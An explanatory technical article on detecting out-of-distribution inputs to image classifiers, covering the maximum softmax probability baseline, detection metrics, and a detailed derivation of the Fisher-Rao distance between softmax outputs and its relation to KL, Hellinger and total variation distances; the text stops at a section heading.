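# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with the Fisher-Rao distance between softmax outputs

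## How can a classifier's outputs reveal an input it was not trained for?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source than a model's training data. Neural classifiers especially need it because they assign every input to one class from a fixed list, even when none fits. Many detectors identify OOD inputs using the numbers that the classifier already produces. One of them uses the Fisher-Rao distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

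An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, sorts images into ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. If it is given a house number from SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from street photographs, none of the ten classes is correct. The classifier still returns ten probabilities that add up to 1, as it would for an in-distribution image (one from the same source as the training data). A detector has to find evidence of the mismatch in those ten probabilities.

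### Logits, softmax and temperature

The last layer of the network computes one real number per class, the logit. Logits can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ of $C$ classes into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T > 0$ is the temperature, and $T = 1$ gives ordinary softmax. Suppose the house number produces a logit of 5 for ship, 3 for truck and 0 for each of the other eight classes.

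| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 5 | 0.841 | 0.217 |
| Truck | 3 | 0.114 | 0.145 |
| Each of the other eight | 0 | 0.006 | 0.080 |

At $T = 1$ the output looks like a fairly confident "ship". At $T = 5$ the same logits give a distribution fairly close to uniform, which would be 0.10 for every class. "Ship" still ranks first because dividing all logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

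Temperature matters to a detector, however, because it can change the order of the inputs. A second image might have a logit of 4 for ship and 0 for the other nine classes. At $T = 1$, its largest probability is 0.858, slightly above the house number's 0.841. At $T = 5$, it is 0.198, slightly below the house number's 0.217, so a detector that ranks images by their largest probability would swap the two.

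Temperature scaling is best known as a way to calibrate a classifier so that, for example, predictions made with probability 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The usual method, described in *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), picks the $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood (the penalty for giving the true class a low probability) on held-out data. For an overconfident network, this raises the entropy of the output, spreading the probability more evenly across classes, as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) illustrates. The best temperature for OOD detection may be different, because the goal is to separate in-distribution inputs from OOD ones, whether or not the probabilities are accurate.

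Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits and keeps only the differences between them, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) argue that softmax can discard useful information in this way, and they prefer scores computed from the logits.

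### From a score to a decision

A detector reduces each output to a single number, the OOD score, and compares it with a threshold. If a high score means "unfamiliar", as with a distance, the detector accepts inputs at or below the threshold and flags the rest. If a low score means "unfamiliar", negating the score lets the detector use the same rule. Developers can set the threshold from in-distribution data alone, which helps because they can't anticipate every unfamiliar input that a deployed classifier will meet. They often choose the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

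The standard metrics treat in-distribution as the positive class. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of OOD inputs that it flags. "TNR at 95% TPR" is the share of OOD inputs flagged when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. FPR95, the false positive rate at the same threshold, is 100% minus that figure. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random in-distribution input ranks as more in-distribution than a random OOD input. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

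Suppose a detector scores each image by its largest softmax probability and treats low scores as suspicious. Seventeen of twenty in-distribution images score above 0.95, and the other three score 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50. Five OOD images score 0.93, 0.80, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.30. Accepting scores of 0.70 or higher keeps 19 of the 20 in-distribution images (95%) and flags three of the five OOD images, so TNR at 95% TPR is 60% and FPR95 is 40%. AUROC is the share of pairs of one in-distribution and one OOD image in which the in-distribution image scores higher. This is true of 93 of the 100 pairs, so AUROC is 93% even though the detector misses two of the five OOD images at this threshold.

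These figures don't depend on how common OOD inputs are, but the share of alarms that are correct does. If one input in a thousand is OOD, the detector above will flag about 60 OOD inputs and 4,995 in-distribution ones in every 100,000, so only about 1% of its alarms will be correct. Papers also differ in which class they treat as positive. Raina and Schmah use OOD, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones, which is not comparable with FPR95 as defined here. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

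### The baseline: maximum softmax probability

The score in the illustration has a history. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest entry of the ordinary softmax output:

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_i \, p_i(x)$$

A low maximum softmax probability (MSP) suggests that an input is out-of-distribution. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, MSP reached an AUROC of 95% against photographs of scenes and 97% against random noise. With a classifier for handwritten digits, it reached 85% against letters in printed typefaces. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the work that introduced this method also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection".

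MSP can help detect OOD inputs as long as it is lower on them than on in-distribution inputs, even if it is high on both. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed Gaussian noise to their digit classifier, the average MSP was 91%, far too high for images with no digit in them. The AUROC was still 90%, because most real digits had an even higher MSP. MSP is therefore useful for ranking inputs, even though it is a poor measure of confidence on its own.

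Current comparisons still include MSP, but it usually no longer ranks near the top. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that MSP averages 81.55% AUROC and 57.14% FPR95 over five OOD test sets for ImageNet, a photograph collection whose standard version has a thousand classes. Temperature scaling alone raises the average AUROC to 83.39%. MSP's AUROC varies widely between test sets. It is 88.41% on nature photographs from iNaturalist and 72.09% on SSB-hard, a set of classes chosen to resemble the training classes.

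MSP's weakness is that networks can be very confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) measured the house-number case in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Their CIFAR-10 network had a mean MSP of 0.949 on its own test images and 0.800 on SVHN. MSP separated the two sets with an AUROC of 85.0%, but FPR95 was 78.3%, so the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepts nearly four in five house numbers.

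A classifier can be confident about an unrelated image partly because training rewards features that distinguish the known classes from one another, and the image may happen to have some of them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-dog classifier that confidently mislabels an airplane because of features that separate cats from dogs. Such errors can be systematic. In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a classifier for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 put most of the SVHN images into a single class. Normalisation adds to the problem because the probabilities must sum to 1, so confidence in one class suppresses all the others. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors for plant-disease images, names this as a source of inflated confidence.

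Hein and colleagues also proved that in networks built from ReLU units, scaling up almost any input drives one softmax probability toward 1, given a mild condition on the network's weights. These very common units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. A network built from them divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are linear functions of the input plus a constant. An input multiplied by ever larger factors eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the factor. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature does not help, because the gaps still grow.

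Real images have bounded pixel values, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Researchers therefore scaled up random noise until their CIFAR-10 network gave it 99.9% confidence, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. The network's confidence stayed above 95% in 99.9% of cases. Retraining the network to give uniform outputs on noise and on adversarially altered noise lowered FPR95 on house numbers from 78.3% to 11.8%. Retraining is not an option for a detector that must work with a finished network. If such a detector reads only softmax outputs, whether one entry or all ten, it cannot distinguish a house number with 0.999 on "ship" from a ship with the same output.

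### How much of the network the detector can see

A detector with more access has more to work with. Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022), in *IGEOOD*, distinguish three settings:

- **Black-box.** The detector sees only the outputs, as a customer of an online classification service would.
- **Grey-box.** The detector may also use gradients, which describe how the output responds to small changes in the input. It can nudge each image slightly before scoring it, which may widen the gap between in-distribution and OOD scores, but the score itself must still come from the softmax output.
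- **White-box.** The detector may read the hidden layers, where the network holds information about the image that the final probabilities no longer contain.

MSP is a black-box score. Temperature scaling also works in the black-box setting, even when a service returns probabilities but not logits, because raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the new total gives the same result as dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax. A black-box detector that compares new outputs with those of the training classes also needs labelled in-distribution examples to run through the classifier beforehand.

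### Unfamiliar, wrong or ambiguous

A spread-out softmax output does not prove that an input is OOD. The network may be misclassifying an ordinary image, or the image may be ambiguous, such as a scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9. For an ambiguous image, a spread-out output is correct.

The first MSP experiments show how OOD inputs can be confused with errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel used MSP to detect both, and on CIFAR-10 the images their network misclassified had an average MSP of 80%. The OOD images averaged 72% for scenes and 77% for noise, so no MSP threshold could reliably separate errors from OOD inputs. The goals of detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs can even conflict. Earlier work summarised in *VOLTA* (2026) found that many methods that beat MSP at OOD detection are worse than MSP at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

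Ambiguity is harder to study because most test sets contain too little of it. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) trained networks on an equal mix of ordinary digits and Ambiguous-MNIST, a set of generated digit images that each have several plausible labels. The networks gave the ambiguous digits high-entropy outputs whatever their architecture, even though these digits were in-distribution. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) similarly found that softmax scores were good at picking out ambiguous images, but that OOD images sometimes produced the same softmax outputs as in-distribution ones.

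Li and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, where many photographs show objects from more than one class. Output scores separated these multi-label photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. On the "striped" category of a texture collection, all the scores they tried performed about as well as chance. Averaged over 14 models and their test sets, FPR95 for MSP and similar scores exceeded 60%. They conclude that uncertainty about which label fits differs from uncertainty about whether any label fits, and that changing the scoring rule cannot turn one into the other. The argument is convincing as a limit on what outputs can reveal, but it does not imply that all output scores are equally good, and they describe MSP as still highly competitive on benchmarks.

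### Using the whole probability vector

MSP uses only the largest entry of the output. Suppose two images both get 0.6 for "cat". The first has its remaining 0.4 on "dog", and the second has it spread evenly over the other nine classes. MSP gives both the same score. But if the classifier usually puts most of the remaining probability on "dog" when it is unsure about a cat photograph from the training data, the second output is unusual.

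There is some evidence that the other entries carry a usable signal. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* trained a decision tree on the logits of both in-distribution and OOD images to tell the two apart. The logit of the predicted class was almost always the most important, but several others mattered too. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found something similar in CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, where the logits below the largest one were typically higher for OOD images than for in-distribution images.

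One way to use this signal is to record what the outputs for each class normally look like and measure how far a new output departs from them. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach with hidden-layer features in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They reason that an image far from every class can still lie well to one side of a decision boundary and so get a high softmax probability, but its distance to a typical member of each class remains large. Gomes and colleagues had already applied the idea to softmax outputs in Igeood, the main method discussed below. Igeood summarises the training outputs of each class in one typical distribution, the class centroid, and measures the Fisher-Rao distance from a new input's whole probability vector to each centroid.

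## What is the Fisher-Rao distance between two softmax outputs, and how large can it be?

The Fisher-Rao distance between two softmax outputs $p$ and $q$ over the same $C$ classes is

$$d(p,q) = 2\arccos\left(\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}\right)$$

The sum is the Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC), which measures how much the two distributions overlap. The distance is 0 when the outputs are equal and approaches its maximum, $\pi \approx 3.14$, as the overlap disappears. The formula has square roots and an arccosine because the distance is the length of the shortest path between the two outputs, and Fisher information sets the length of each small step along that path.

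### How long is a small step?

Suppose a network has only two classes, ship and truck, and we draw $n$ labels at random with the probabilities in its output. If $\theta$ is the probability of ship, the observed share of ships has a standard error of $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$. Telling $\theta = 0.50$ from $\theta = 0.51$ takes about 10,000 draws if the gap of 0.01 has to equal two standard errors. Telling 0.98 from 0.99 takes only about 600, even though the gap is the same, because almost every draw is a ship and the observed share fluctuates less.

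Fisher information expresses this as a number. It is the average squared rate at which the log-probability of a drawn label $Y$ changes as $\theta$ changes:

$$I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{d}{d\theta}\log p(Y;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

A ship label has probability $\theta$, and $\log\theta$ changes at the rate $1/\theta$. A truck label has probability $1-\theta$, and its logarithm changes at the rate $-1/(1-\theta)$. Averaging the squares gives

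$$I(\theta) = \theta\cdot\frac{1}{\theta^2} + (1-\theta)\cdot\frac{1}{(1-\theta)^2} = \frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}$$

The Fisher information $I(\theta)$ is 4 at $\theta = 0.50$ and 51 at $\theta = 0.98$. A small step $d\theta$ has length $\sqrt{I(\theta)}\,d\theta$. The step from 0.50 to 0.51 therefore has length 0.020, and the step from 0.98 to 0.99 has length 0.083.

The same reasoning works for any number of classes. If each probability $p_i$ changes by a small amount $dp_i$, its logarithm changes by $dp_i/p_i$, and the average square of that change is

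$$ds^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i\left(\frac{dp_i}{p_i}\right)^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{C}\frac{dp_i^2}{p_i}$$

A change of 0.01 therefore adds more length in a class that had little probability than in a class that had a lot.

### From small steps to a shortest path

A path from $p$ to $q$ is a series of distributions that changes gradually from one into the other. Adding up its small steps gives its length:

$$L = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{C}\frac{\dot p_i(t)^2}{p_i(t)}}\;dt$$

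where $\dot p_i(t)$ is the rate at which the $i$-th probability changes along the path. The Fisher-Rao distance is the length of the shortest path, which geometers call a geodesic.

Miyamoto, Meneghetti and colleagues (2023), in *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher–Rao Distance*, trace the distance to a suggestion by Harold Hotelling in 1930 and a paper by C. R. Rao in 1945. Rao later described his original reasons for choosing it as heuristic. Burbea and Rao (1980), in *Entropy Differential Metric, Distance and Divergence Measures in Probability Spaces*, add that later work on discriminating between distributions gave the choice better support, and that Atkinson and Mitchell had recently calculated the distance for several families of distributions. Igeood's derivation draws on Atkinson and Mitchell's paper.

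The Fisher-Rao distance is preferable to the straight-line distance between probability vectors because it doesn't change when a class is split into labels that add no information about the image. Suppose we split the two-class network's "truck" class into "truck A" and "truck B", and always give each of them half of the old truck probability. Outputs of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6) become (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The straight-line distance between them falls from 0.707 to 0.612, while the Fisher-Rao distance stays at 1.129.

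Miyamoto and colleagues cite a theorem that the Fisher metric is, up to a constant factor, the only Riemannian metric (a smooth rule for the lengths of small steps) that is invariant under sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps all the information in the data about which distribution they came from. Merging truck A with truck B is an example. The theorem makes the Fisher-Rao distance a natural way to compare distributions, but experiments are needed to tell whether it separates OOD inputs from in-distribution ones better than cruder measures do.

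### Why logits are awkward coordinates

Finding a shortest path usually requires solving differential equations, and Miyamoto and colleagues found closed formulas for only a limited number of families of distributions. Softmax outputs have a closed formula, but it is hard to see from the logits.

If the logits change by small amounts $v_1, \dots, v_C$ at temperature 1, then $\log p_i$ changes by $v_i$ minus the average change $\bar v = \sum_j p_j v_j$. The squared length of the step is

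$$ds^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2$$

which is the variance of the logit changes under the distribution $p$. When every logit rises by the same amount, the variance is zero and so is the length. That is right, since such a change leaves the softmax output as it was. But it means that the Fisher information matrix, which turns a change in coordinates into a squared length, is singular in logit coordinates: it has no inverse. Gomes and colleagues point out that its rank is at most $C-1$, because $C$ probabilities that sum to 1 have only $C-1$ degrees of freedom. The definition of the distance that they start from requires a matrix that gives every change of coordinates a positive length, so they change coordinates.

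### The square-root map to a sphere

The new coordinates write each probability as a square:

$$q(y) = \frac{z_y^2}{4}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad z_y = 2\sqrt{q(y)}$$

Since the probabilities sum to 1, the squares $z_y^2$ sum to 4. The point $z$ therefore lies on a sphere of radius 2 around the origin, in the part where no coordinate is negative. With three classes, this part is one eighth of an ordinary sphere. Its corners are the three one-hot distributions, each of which puts all its probability on one class, and the uniform distribution lies in the middle.

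In these coordinates the Fisher information matrix is as simple as it could be. The logarithm of $q(y)$ is $2\log z_y - \log 4$. Its derivative is $2/z_y$ with respect to $z_y$ and 0 with respect to every other coordinate. If $e_y$ is the vector with a 1 in position $y$ and 0 elsewhere, the matrix is

$$G(z) = \sum_{y=1}^{C} \frac{z_y^2}{4}\left(\frac{2}{z_y}\right)^2 e_y e_y^\top = \sum_{y=1}^{C} e_y e_y^\top = I$$

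The identity matrix gives ordinary Euclidean length, $ds^2 = \sum_y dz_y^2$. This agrees with the earlier formula, because changing $q(y)$ by $dq(y)$ changes $z_y$ by $dq(y)/\sqrt{q(y)}$, and the squares of these changes sum to $\sum_y dq(y)^2/q(y)$.

The map to the sphere thus preserves the length of every path. Miyamoto and colleagues give the full proof and note that the map also extends the Fisher metric to distributions with zero entries, where $dp_i^2/p_i$ would involve dividing by zero. One-hot distributions therefore have a well-defined distance to every other distribution.

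The shortest path on a sphere is an arc of a great circle, and its length is the radius times the angle between the endpoints as seen from the centre. For the points $z$ and $z'$ that represent $p$ and $q$, the angle $\varphi$ satisfies

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{z^\top z'}{2\cdot 2} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{C} 2\sqrt{p_i}\cdot 2\sqrt{q_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{C}\sqrt{p_i q_i} = \mathrm{BC}$$

Multiplying the angle by the radius gives $d = 2\arccos(\mathrm{BC})$. The arc stays in the part of the sphere that represents distributions, because each of its points is a combination of $z$ and $z'$ with non-negative weights. The shortest arc is unique because two points in this part of the sphere are at most 90 degrees apart.

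### A worked example

Take $p = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05)$ and $q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$, a confident output and a hesitant one with the same top class. Their overlap is

$$\mathrm{BC} = \sqrt{0.9\cdot 0.4} + 2\sqrt{0.05\cdot 0.3} = 0.600 + 0.245 = 0.845$$

The angle is $\arccos(0.845) = 0.564$ radians, or about 32 degrees, and the distance is $d = 1.129$. That is 36% of the maximum.

The two-class step lengths provide an independent check. Both outputs divide the remaining probability equally between the last two classes, so merging those classes leaves the distance unchanged, and it is enough to compare (0.9, 0.1) with (0.4, 0.6). Integrating the step length $1/\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$ from 0.4 to 0.9 gives

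$$2\left(\arcsin\sqrt{0.9} - \arcsin\sqrt{0.4}\right) = 2\,(1.249 - 0.685) = 1.129$$

The halfway point of the arc is (0.678, 0.161, 0.161), whereas the plain average of the two outputs is (0.65, 0.175, 0.175). The arc and the straight line of weighted averages pass through the same distributions here, but at different speeds. With three or more classes, the two routes can differ. *How Inefficient Is Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) proves that the straight line is at most $\pi/(2\sqrt2)$, or about 1.11, times as long as the arc. The ratio comes close to this limit when a little probability moves from one unlikely class to another. For example, between (0.98, 0.02, 0) and (0.98, 0, 0.02), the straight line has length 0.444 and the arc has length 0.401.

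### The range from 0 to π

BC is at least 0 because none of its terms is negative, and at most 1 because it is the cosine of an angle. As BC rises from 0 to 1, its arccosine falls from 90 degrees ($\pi/2$ radians) to 0. The distance is twice this angle in radians, so it falls from $\pi$ to 0.

The distance is 0 only if BC is 1, which means the two points on the sphere coincide and $p = q$. It is $\pi$ only if BC is 0, which means no class has positive probability in both distributions. Softmax gives every class a positive probability as long as the logits are finite, so in exact arithmetic two softmax outputs are less than $\pi$ apart. Computers round very small probabilities to zero, so a computed distance can reach $\pi$. Rounding can also push BC slightly above 1, where the arccosine is undefined, so an implementation should cap BC at 1.

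| Pair of distributions | BC | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal distributions | 1 | 0 |
| One-hot, and 0.99 on the same class | 0.995 | 0.200 |
| One-hot, and uniform over 2 classes | 0.707 | 1.571 |
| One-hot, and uniform over 10 classes | 0.316 | 2.498 |
| One-hot, and uniform over 1,000 classes | 0.032 | 3.078 |
| One-hot on two different classes | 0 | 3.142 |

When $p$ is one-hot on class $k$, every term but one is zero and the distance reduces to $2\arccos\sqrt{q_k}$. The distance does not depend on how $q$ divides its remaining probability among the other classes. A uniform output over $C$ classes has $q_k = 1/C$, so its distance from every one-hot distribution increases with $C$. This distance is 80% of the maximum with ten classes and 98% with a thousand. Raw distances from classifiers with different numbers of classes are therefore not directly comparable.

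The distance also rises steeply from 0. Moving a small share $\varepsilon$ of the probability away from a one-hot distribution gives a distance of about $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so moving 1% of the probability gives 6% of the maximum distance.

### Steps in probability and steps in logits

It would be easy to conclude that the distance is most sensitive when the network is confident. That is true for changes in probability, but the reverse holds for changes in the logits. Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, derived the two-class distance in terms of the gap $h$ between the two logits:

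$$d = 2\left|\arctan\left(e^{h'/2}\right) - \arctan\left(e^{h/2}\right)\right|$$

With two classes, raising the gap between the logits from 0 to 2 increases the larger probability from 0.5 to 0.881 and moves the softmax output a Fisher-Rao distance of 0.866. Raising the gap from 6 to 8 increases that probability from 0.9975 to 0.9997 and moves the output only 0.063. Once a network is confident, even a large further increase in the gap adds little distance.

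Picot and colleagues also proved that the two-class distance never exceeds half the change in the gap, which is 1 in both cases here. The variance formula extends this bound to any number of classes. Let $R$ be the difference between the largest and smallest of the $C$ logit changes from one output to the other, counting decreases as negative. Numbers within a range of width $R$ have a standard deviation of at most $R/2$, so if the logits move in a straight line between the two outputs, the length of the path at temperature $T$ is at most $R/(2T)$. The Fisher-Rao distance is the length of the shortest path, so it is also at most $R/(2T)$.

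The house number and the second image from the discussion of temperature had almost equal largest probabilities at $T=1$, but their outputs are 0.512 apart because the house number's output has far more of the remaining probability on truck. At $T=5$ the distance shrinks to 0.193. From the house number to the second image, the logits change by $-1$ for ship, $-3$ for truck and 0 for the other classes, so $R$ is 3, and the bound is 1.5 at $T=1$ and 0.3 at $T=5$. Any Fisher-Rao distance between softmax outputs depends on the temperature, so a threshold set at one temperature won't work at another.

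### Kullback-Leibler divergence

Machine learning more often compares distributions with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\parallel q) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This is the average, over labels drawn from $p$, of the log of how much more probable each label is under $p$ than under $q$. Picot and colleagues give an inequality that ties it to the Fisher-Rao distance:

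$$1-\cos\left(\frac{d}{2}\right) \le \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\parallel q)$$

The proof needs only the fact that $-\log t \ge 1-t$ for every positive $t$. Writing each ratio as the square of its square root and then setting $t = \sqrt{q_i/p_i}$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\parallel q) = -2\sum_i p_i\log\sqrt{\frac{q_i}{p_i}} \;\ge\; 2\sum_i p_i\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{q_i}{p_i}}\right) = 2\left(1-\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}\right) = 2\,(1-\mathrm{BC})$$

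The sums run over the classes with $p_i > 0$. Since $\mathrm{BC} = \cos(d/2)$, dividing by 2 completes the proof. In the worked example, the left-hand side of the inequality is 0.155. The KL divergence is 0.551 from $p$ to $q$ and 0.751 from $q$ to $p$. Half of these values are 0.275 and 0.375, both greater than 0.155, so the inequality holds in both directions.

The lower bound is loose even for neighbouring distributions, where the KL divergence is approximately $d^2/2$, about twice the bound. This approximation is still fairly good in the worked example, where $d^2/2$ is 0.637 and falls between the two KL values.

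The two measures differ when the distributions are far apart. KL depends on which distribution comes first and has no upper limit, while the Fisher-Rao distance is symmetric and never exceeds $\pi$. The table compares the two-class output $p = (0.9, 0.1)$ with outputs $q = (1-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$ that give the second class less and less probability.

| ε | Logit gap of q | KL from p to q | KL from q to p | Fisher-Rao distance |
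|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.367 | 0.100 | 0.580 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 1.056 | 0.105 | 0.642 |
| 0.000000000001 | 27.6 | 2.438 | 0.105 | 0.643 |

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ grows without limit, by about 0.69 for each factor of a thousand, while the Fisher-Rao distance levels off at 0.644. A single class with a tiny probability can therefore dominate a KL score but not a Fisher-Rao score. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether differences between tiny probabilities help to identify OOD inputs.

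The Fisher-Rao distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, unlike the KL divergence. This means that going from $p$ to $q$ through a third distribution is never shorter than going directly. For example, if two reference distributions are 3.0 apart and an output is within 0.2 of one, it is at least 2.8 from the other.

There is some evidence that the choice between KL and Fisher-Rao matters in practice, though it comes from training rather than detection. Picot and colleagues trained image classifiers to give similar outputs for an image and an adversarially altered copy, penalising the difference with either KL or the squared Fisher-Rao distance. Accuracy under attack was 50.47% with KL and 51.45% with Fisher-Rao on CIFAR-10, and 25.89% and 26.42% on CIFAR-100. The gains are small, as one might expect if the two outputs are usually close together, where KL and $d^2/2$ are nearly equal.

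### Hellinger distance

The Hellinger distance uses the same square roots but measures the straight line between the two points instead of the arc:

$$H(p,q) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2} = \sqrt{1-\mathrm{BC}}$$

The second form comes from expanding the squares, since the probabilities in each distribution sum to 1. Replacing BC with $\cos(d/2)$ and using the identity $1-\cos x = 2\sin^2(x/2)$ gives

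$$H = \sqrt2\,\sin\left(\frac{d}{4}\right)$$

For the worked example, $\sqrt{1-0.845}$ and $\sqrt2\sin(0.282)$ both equal 0.394. $H$ ranges from 0 to 1. Some authors, including Miyamoto and colleagues, omit the factor of ½ under the root, so their values are $\sqrt2$ times as large.

On the sphere of radius 2, the straight line (chord) between the two points has length $2\sqrt2\,H$. In the example, the chord is 1.114, which is 1.3% shorter than the arc of 1.129. The gap is widest at the maximum distance, where the chord is 2.828 and the arc is 3.142.

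The chord cuts through the inside of the sphere, where the squared coordinates add up to less than 4, so the points between its endpoints represent sets of numbers that sum to less than 1. In the worked example, the numbers at the midpoint sum to 0.922. Mielke (2025), in *Some notes on the Hellinger distance*, accordingly treats Hellinger as a distance on all measures, whatever their total, and Fisher-Rao as the distance it induces when every point on the path must be a probability distribution. The two are easy to confuse in older work. Burbea and Rao's formula for distributions over a finite set of outcomes gives the length of the chord, which is the shortest path only if the total may vary along the way.

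### Total variation distance

Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{C}|p_i-q_i|$$

It is also the largest gap between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ assign to any group of classes. In the worked example, TV is 0.5, because $p$ gives the top class 0.9 and $q$ gives it 0.4. The Fisher-Rao distance limits TV from both sides:

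$$1-\cos\left(\frac d2\right) \;\le\; \mathrm{TV} \;\le\; \sin\left(\frac d2\right)$$

Both limits follow from the factorisation $|p_i-q_i| = |\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}|\,(\sqrt{p_i}+\sqrt{q_i})$. For the lower limit, the difference of two non-negative numbers is never larger than their sum, so

$$1-\mathrm{BC} = \frac12\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2 \le \frac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i| = \mathrm{TV}$$

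For the upper limit, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds a sum of products by the product of two root sums of squares:

$$\mathrm{TV} \le \frac12\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}+\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2} = \frac12\sqrt{(2-2\,\mathrm{BC})(2+2\,\mathrm{BC})} = \sqrt{1-\mathrm{BC}^2}$$

The last expression equals $\sin(d/2)$. In the worked example, the limits are 0.155 and 0.535, with TV between them at 0.5.

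Within these limits, TV and Fisher-Rao distance can rank pairs of distributions differently. The distributions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) are closer than the pair in the worked example by TV (0.4 versus 0.5), but farther apart by Fisher-Rao distance (1.369 versus 1.129). Fisher-Rao gives extra weight to the two classes whose probability rises from zero.

### When the arccosine matters

Hellinger distance and Fisher-Rao distance always put pairs of distributions in the same order, because both rise whenever BC falls. *GSVD for Geometry-Grounded Dataset Comparison* (2026), which uses these quantities to compare histograms, describes them as equivalent up to a monotone transform. A detector that compares each output with a single reference, or only with the nearest of several, would flag the same inputs using $d$, $H$ or $1-\mathrm{BC}$, provided that its threshold accepts the same share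 of in-distribution inputs. In both cases the arccosine changes only the scale of the score, so AUROC and TNR at 95% TPR stay the same.

Adding several distances is different. For example, one reference may put all its probability on ship and another all of it on truck. We can then compare an output that puts all its probability on ship with one that splits it equally between ship and truck.

| Quantity added over the two references | Output all on ship | Output split equally | Larger total |
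|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − BC | 1.000 | 0.586 | All on ship |
| Hellinger distance | 1.000 | 1.082 | Split equally |
| Fisher-Rao distance | 3.142 | 3.142 | Neither |

The Fisher-Rao totals are equal because the split output lies on the shortest path between the two references, so its distances to them add up to the length of that path. The confident output looks more unusual if the total is based on $1-\mathrm{BC}$, and the split output does if it is based on Hellinger distance. The arccosine can therefore change which inputs a detector flags when its score sums distances, as Igeood's does.

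### What the distance does not measure

The formula depends only on the two outputs, not on the inputs that produced them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), which the network reduces to ten probabilities with nine degrees of freedom. Very different images can therefore have the same output and be at distance 0. The Fisher-Rao distance is a true distance between probability vectors, but between images it is only what Burbea and Rao call a pseudo-distance, a measure that behaves like a distance except that it can be 0 between different things.

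The shortest path runs through the set of all distributions over the classes, including some that the network may never produce for any real photograph. It does not follow a gradual change from one image to another. Two outputs can therefore be close on the sphere even if changing one image into the other would have to produce very different outputs along the way.

The distance's statistical meaning is also of limited use for detection, because Fisher information describes how hard it is to tell two distributions apart from randomly drawn labels. A detector reads the probabilities directly, so it can distinguish outputs of 0.50 and 0.51 without 10,000 draws. It has to determine whether an output is typical of in-distribution inputs, which depends on how much the outputs for those inputs normally vary. If a classifier's outputs for ordinary ships are widely scattered, a distance of 0.5 from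 the typical ship output may be unremarkable. For a class with tightly clustered outputs, the same distance may be strong evidence that an input is out-of-distribution.

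## How does the distance become a score for a single input?

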